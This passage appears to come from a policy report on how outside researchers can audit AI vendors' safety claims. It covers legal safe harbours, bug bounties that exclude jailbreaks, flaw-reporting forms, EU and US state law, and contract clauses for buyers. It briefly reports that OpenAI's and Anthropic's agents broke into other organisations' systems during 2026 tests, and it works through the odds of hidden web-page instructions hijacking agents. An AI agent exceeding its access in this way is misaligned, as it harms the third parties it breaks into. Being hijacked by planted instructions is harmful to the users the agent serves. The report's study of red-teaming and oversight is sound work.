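The legal promise matters in the United States because of two laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorization, and companies have used it against security researchers. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets companies sue people who get around technical protections on copyrighted material. In its dispute with the New York Times, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

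An attacker could claim to be a researcher, so the proposed legal protection depends on what the person did. Someone who broke the law, exposed private data or ignored the rules for disclosing a flaw would lose it. A court can examine this conduct afterwards, but a vendor often has to decide within hours whether to suspend an account. For the technical safe harbour, Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits could vouch for researchers in advance, or that vendors could give reasons for suspensions and hear appeals. Vouching would prevent a suspension from interrupting the test, but someone like the artist may have no institution to vouch for them. They could still appeal, though only after the test had stopped.

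In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for reporting security flaws, published a standard legal promise that AI companies can adopt. The table compares its terms, described in HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, with those of the original proposal and of the policy Anthropic posted in May 2026 for its public bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding faults.

| | Longpre and colleagues' proposal | HackerOne's standard terms | Anthropic's bug bounty policy |
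|---|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Any behaviour that the usage policy prohibits | Model behaviour, including ways around safeguards | Faults in infrastructure and code; jailbreaks are out of scope |
| Who judges good faith | Not the company alone | Not the company alone | Anthropic, in its "sole determination" |
| Protection from lawsuits by the company | Yes | Yes | Yes, if Anthropic accepts that the research met its rules |
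| Protection from account bans | Yes | Not part of the described promise | Not part of the promise |

A company can adopt HackerOne's terms without changing the scope of its programme, so it could display the safe-harbour badge and still exclude jailbreaks from its rewards. The field for this safe harbour in Anthropic's HackerOne policy record was blank in May. That is only weak evidence that Anthropic had not adopted it, because the field for HackerOne's older and more common safe harbour was blank too.

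OpenAI widened its safe harbour after reading an early draft of the 2024 proposal. In a 2024 version of its bug bounty terms, OpenAI promised protection for research on "model issues" that follows its policy. This is hard to reconcile with a ban on unsolicited safety testing, and a cautious researcher would want OpenAI to confirm in writing which rule applies.

Safe harbour promises are uncommon among AI vendors. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, collected the disclosure policies of 264 vendors. Of the 48 whose policies mentioned AI flaws, 67% offered some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of the other 120 that had a policy or a security contact. In total, about 54 vendors offered it, or one in five of the sample.

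#### The legal risk that remains

A company can promise not to sue, but it can't bind prosecutors or other companies. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers, but HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). It is least clear whether the policy covers tests for bias or harmful advice. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that speakers at a 2024 workshop called for laws to cover such tests explicitly. HackerOne's terms commit a company to supporting researchers if someone else brings a claim over authorised work.

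Some material is illegal to possess for any purpose, most obviously images of child sexual abuse. A vendor's safe harbour cannot legalise a test that produces such images.

For most text-based research, account suspension still seems more likely than a lawsuit. The harms that Longpre and colleagues report from their own field are mainly suspensions, which a promise not to sue doesn't prevent.

### Bug bounties and researcher programmes

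Vendors invite outsiders to report some flaws, but usually not jailbreaks. Of the policies that Piao and colleagues studied, 11 mentioned jailbreaks and only 3 accepted them as valid reports. Nine out of ten accepted model extraction, in which an attacker copies the model. Google's explanation was that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all of them may be impossible. That is a fair reason not to pay for each one, since a bounty scheme exists to find faults the company can fix. But excluding jailbreaks keeps most of the evidence against the 99% claim out of the usual channel for outsiders.

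The table draws on the policies above, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, the safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March, OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty*, and CyberScoop's account of OpenAI's red-teaming network.

| Programme | How to join | What it covers | Main limit for an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public bounty | Open to the public | Security faults | Jailbreaks earn nothing, though researchers can email them |
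| Anthropic, model safety bounty | Application and non-disclosure agreement | Universal jailbreaks that reveal biological threats; up to $35,000 each | Participants can't publish their findings without permission |
| OpenAI, safety bounty | Open to the public | Hijacked agents, leaked company information, evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks are out of scope |
| OpenAI, biology bounty | Application | Universal jailbreaks; reward raised from $25,000 to $50,000 in 2026 | Covers one kind of harm |
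| OpenAI, red-teaming network | Application and vetting | Tests that OpenAI commissions, for some members as little as 5 to 10 hours a year | OpenAI chooses the work |

Anthropic's model safety bounty gives testers a free endpoint with the same model and classifiers as the company's most advanced live system, which is access that auditors want. But participants may disclose only that the programme exists and that they are in it. They need permission to publish details of the models and classifiers or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. A participant who found that the classifiers missed 5% of harmful questions could therefore tell Anthropic, but would need permission to tell its customers. Attacks that are not universal don't qualify for a reward, however many people could use them.

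OpenAI's safety bounty requires that an attack on its agents work at least half the time. This makes reports easier to confirm but excludes less reliable attacks that still matter when many people are exposed. If hidden instructions on a web page hijack an agent one time in ten, and 20 people's agents visit the page, the attacker has an 88% chance of hijacking at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰).

Another kind of programme changes the system under test. Anthropic's cyber and life-sciences verification programmes let approved users work with adjusted safeguards. Security researchers might need those adjustments to do their jobs, but an auditor who measured the block rate from such an account would be testing a version of the product that the public can't use.

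Getting into a programme can also depend on whom the researcher knows. Longpre and colleagues had a strong impression that contacts at OpenAI improved access to its programmes, and found that other companies might never tell applicants they had been rejected. Commissioned testers depend on the vendor for future work. These programmes find flaws, but a public audit needs testers who can choose their own questions and publish their findings.

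### Reporting a flaw

A researcher who finds a serious failure has to decide whom to tell. At the 2024 workshop, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind pointed out that a fault in a model's API also affects every company that has built a product on it, and nobody had settled who should be told first.

*FLARE-AI* compared 12 reporting systems and found that only 3 allowed anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Most asked for the model's name but not its version, the app or the user's location, details that developers said they needed to reproduce a fault. The paper found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw. Someone who discovered an attack that worked on five companies' models would have to fill in five different forms to report it to all of them.

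Their alternative is a single form that can go to several organisations. It works as follows:

1. The researcher answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A "yes" to the last stops the report and directs the researcher to the proper authorities.
2. The form then shows only the relevant fields. Six are required, and a detailed report can have up to 30.
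3. The software produces a report that other software can read, and suggests developers, security agencies and public databases that should receive it.
4. The researcher downloads the report or sends it to the recipients they choose. The system does not store a copy by default.

Following earlier work by Longpre and others, the design defines a flaw broadly enough to include harmful answers as well as security holes. The team consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but had not yet measured whether the form led to more reports or faster fixes. The form also doesn't protect the person who files it, because a researcher who fills in 30 detailed fields about a jailbreak tells the vendor exactly how they broke its terms of use.

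Publication is a researcher's main leverage if a vendor ignores a report. In its bug bounty policy, Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal a flaw to anyone else until it gives written permission. The company says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing, but it sets no deadline for itself. A fixed limit on the wait, such as 90 days, would protect users while the vendor works on the flaw and prevent an indefinite delay.

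### What the law lets people see

#### The European Union

Companies that put new general-purpose models on the European market have had documentation duties under the EU's AI Act since August 2025. Companies with older models have until August 2027 to comply. The information available under the Act depends on who requests it.

| Who is asking | What the AI Act provides |
|---|---|
| The European Commission | Technical documentation and further information on request; in some circumstances, its own evaluation of the model through an API or by other means, including the source code |
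| An expert appointed by the Commission | Access to carry out that evaluation on the Commission's behalf |
| A company that builds a product on the model | Information about the model's abilities and limits, and a right to complain to the Commission's AI Office |
| Any other researcher | A public summary of the content used to train the model |

A researcher who wants to test the 99% claim therefore gains very little directly. Working with a company that has built a product on the model is more promising, because the company can demand documentation and complain if the vendor doesn't provide it. The Commission can look much deeper, but confidentiality rules restrict what it may publish.

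The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. It first made major use of these powers after OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems that summer. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the replies. Although the Commission has the power to inspect the models, it started with the companies' own accounts.

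The case may depend on the Act's research exemption, which excludes testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disputed whether the Act covered them. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. The exemption should matter less for the 99% claim, which concerns a product already on sale.

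The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, gives outside evaluators more than the Act does. Besides the provisions on time and access before release, its safety chapter commits signatories to giving an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after release. This includes raw chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Signatories also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, and normally not to delay publication by more than 30 business days.

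That is close to what Longpre and colleagues asked for, including protection for accounts. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. But the safety chapter covers only severe, large-scale risks, and vendors choose the evaluators from those who apply, so it would probably not protect an uninvited researcher who tests a model's answers about household cleaners.

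#### Three American states

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and state how far third-party evaluators were involved. They must report serious safety incidents to a state office, but these reports are exempt from public-records requests.

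The law's redaction rules are particularly useful to auditors. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe the redactions and the reasons for them as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Outsiders can't demand that text, but they can learn that something is missing and tell the state's attorney general, who enforces the law.

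SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Most of the requests behind the 99% claim would fall below that threshold, so the vendor could comply fully with SB 53 without ever explaining how it calculated the figure.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. They must report critical incidents to the state within 72 hours. Like California's law, it gives independent researchers no right to inspect a model.

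Illinois's SB 315 will go further by requiring large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. This gives one auditor a legal role but doesn't give others access to the company. The audit's usefulness will also depend on its scope. If the auditor checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework, and the framework doesn't mention a block rate, the audit could be favourable even if the 99% claim were false.

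### Purchasing as leverage

A buyer can demand evidence that a researcher can't, because the vendor wants the contract. The US government has begun to use this power in a limited way. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued a memorandum, M-26-04, on how federal agencies should buy language models. At a minimum, agencies must ask the vendor for four things:

- its acceptable use policy;
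- a model, system or data card;
- guidance for users;
- a way for users to report problems.

The purpose is to check that models are truthful and politically neutral. An agency can ask for more than the minimum, such as details of training and bias tests, but leading vendors already publish most of that minimum. If the vendor behind the 99% claim gave an agency all four documents, the agency might still not know how many prompts the vendor had used.

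Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits in their contracts, with the strictest terms for uses such as health and defence. They also suggest requiring vendors to have insurance that explicitly covers AI-related risks. An insurer would then have its own financial reason to ask how the vendor measured the 99%.

Private customers can negotiate as well. A hospital that plans to use the assistant could ask for terms like these:

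| Clause | What it would say | Problem it solves |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to test | The hospital's auditor may send harmful prompts and attempt jailbreaks, including from undisclosed accounts | The usage policy would otherwise forbid the test |
| No suspension | The vendor will not suspend these accounts without first contacting the hospital | A ban could end the test halfway |
| Notice of changes | The vendor gives 14 days' notice before it changes the model, system prompt or classifiers | The hospital could end up using a system nobody has audited |
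| Records | The vendor supplies the source of each refusal in the hospital's own traffic | The auditor could not tell a safety block from a technical fault |
| Publication | The auditor may publish failure rates immediately, and working attacks after the vendor has had time to fix them | Other customers would never learn the result |
| Remedy | The hospital may end the contract if the block rate falls below 97% on an agreed test | The vendor would have little reason to correct a false claim |

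The first clause is probably the easiest to get. Anthropic's policy already allows jailbreaking with prior authorization, so the company would not need to change its general rules. Anthropic also says it may tailor use restrictions in contracts with some government customers, which shows that a large enough buyer can negotiate terms. A small clinic has much less bargaining power, but several clinics could buy together or share the cost of one auditor.

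A customer that reaches the model through its own software can also record the prompts it sends and the answers it receives. If patients have had proper notice and privacy rules allow it, the hospital could give an auditor a random sample of those records without involving the vendor. The auditor could then estimate how often harmful answers reached the hospital's users, but would not see the raw reasoning or the classifier scores.
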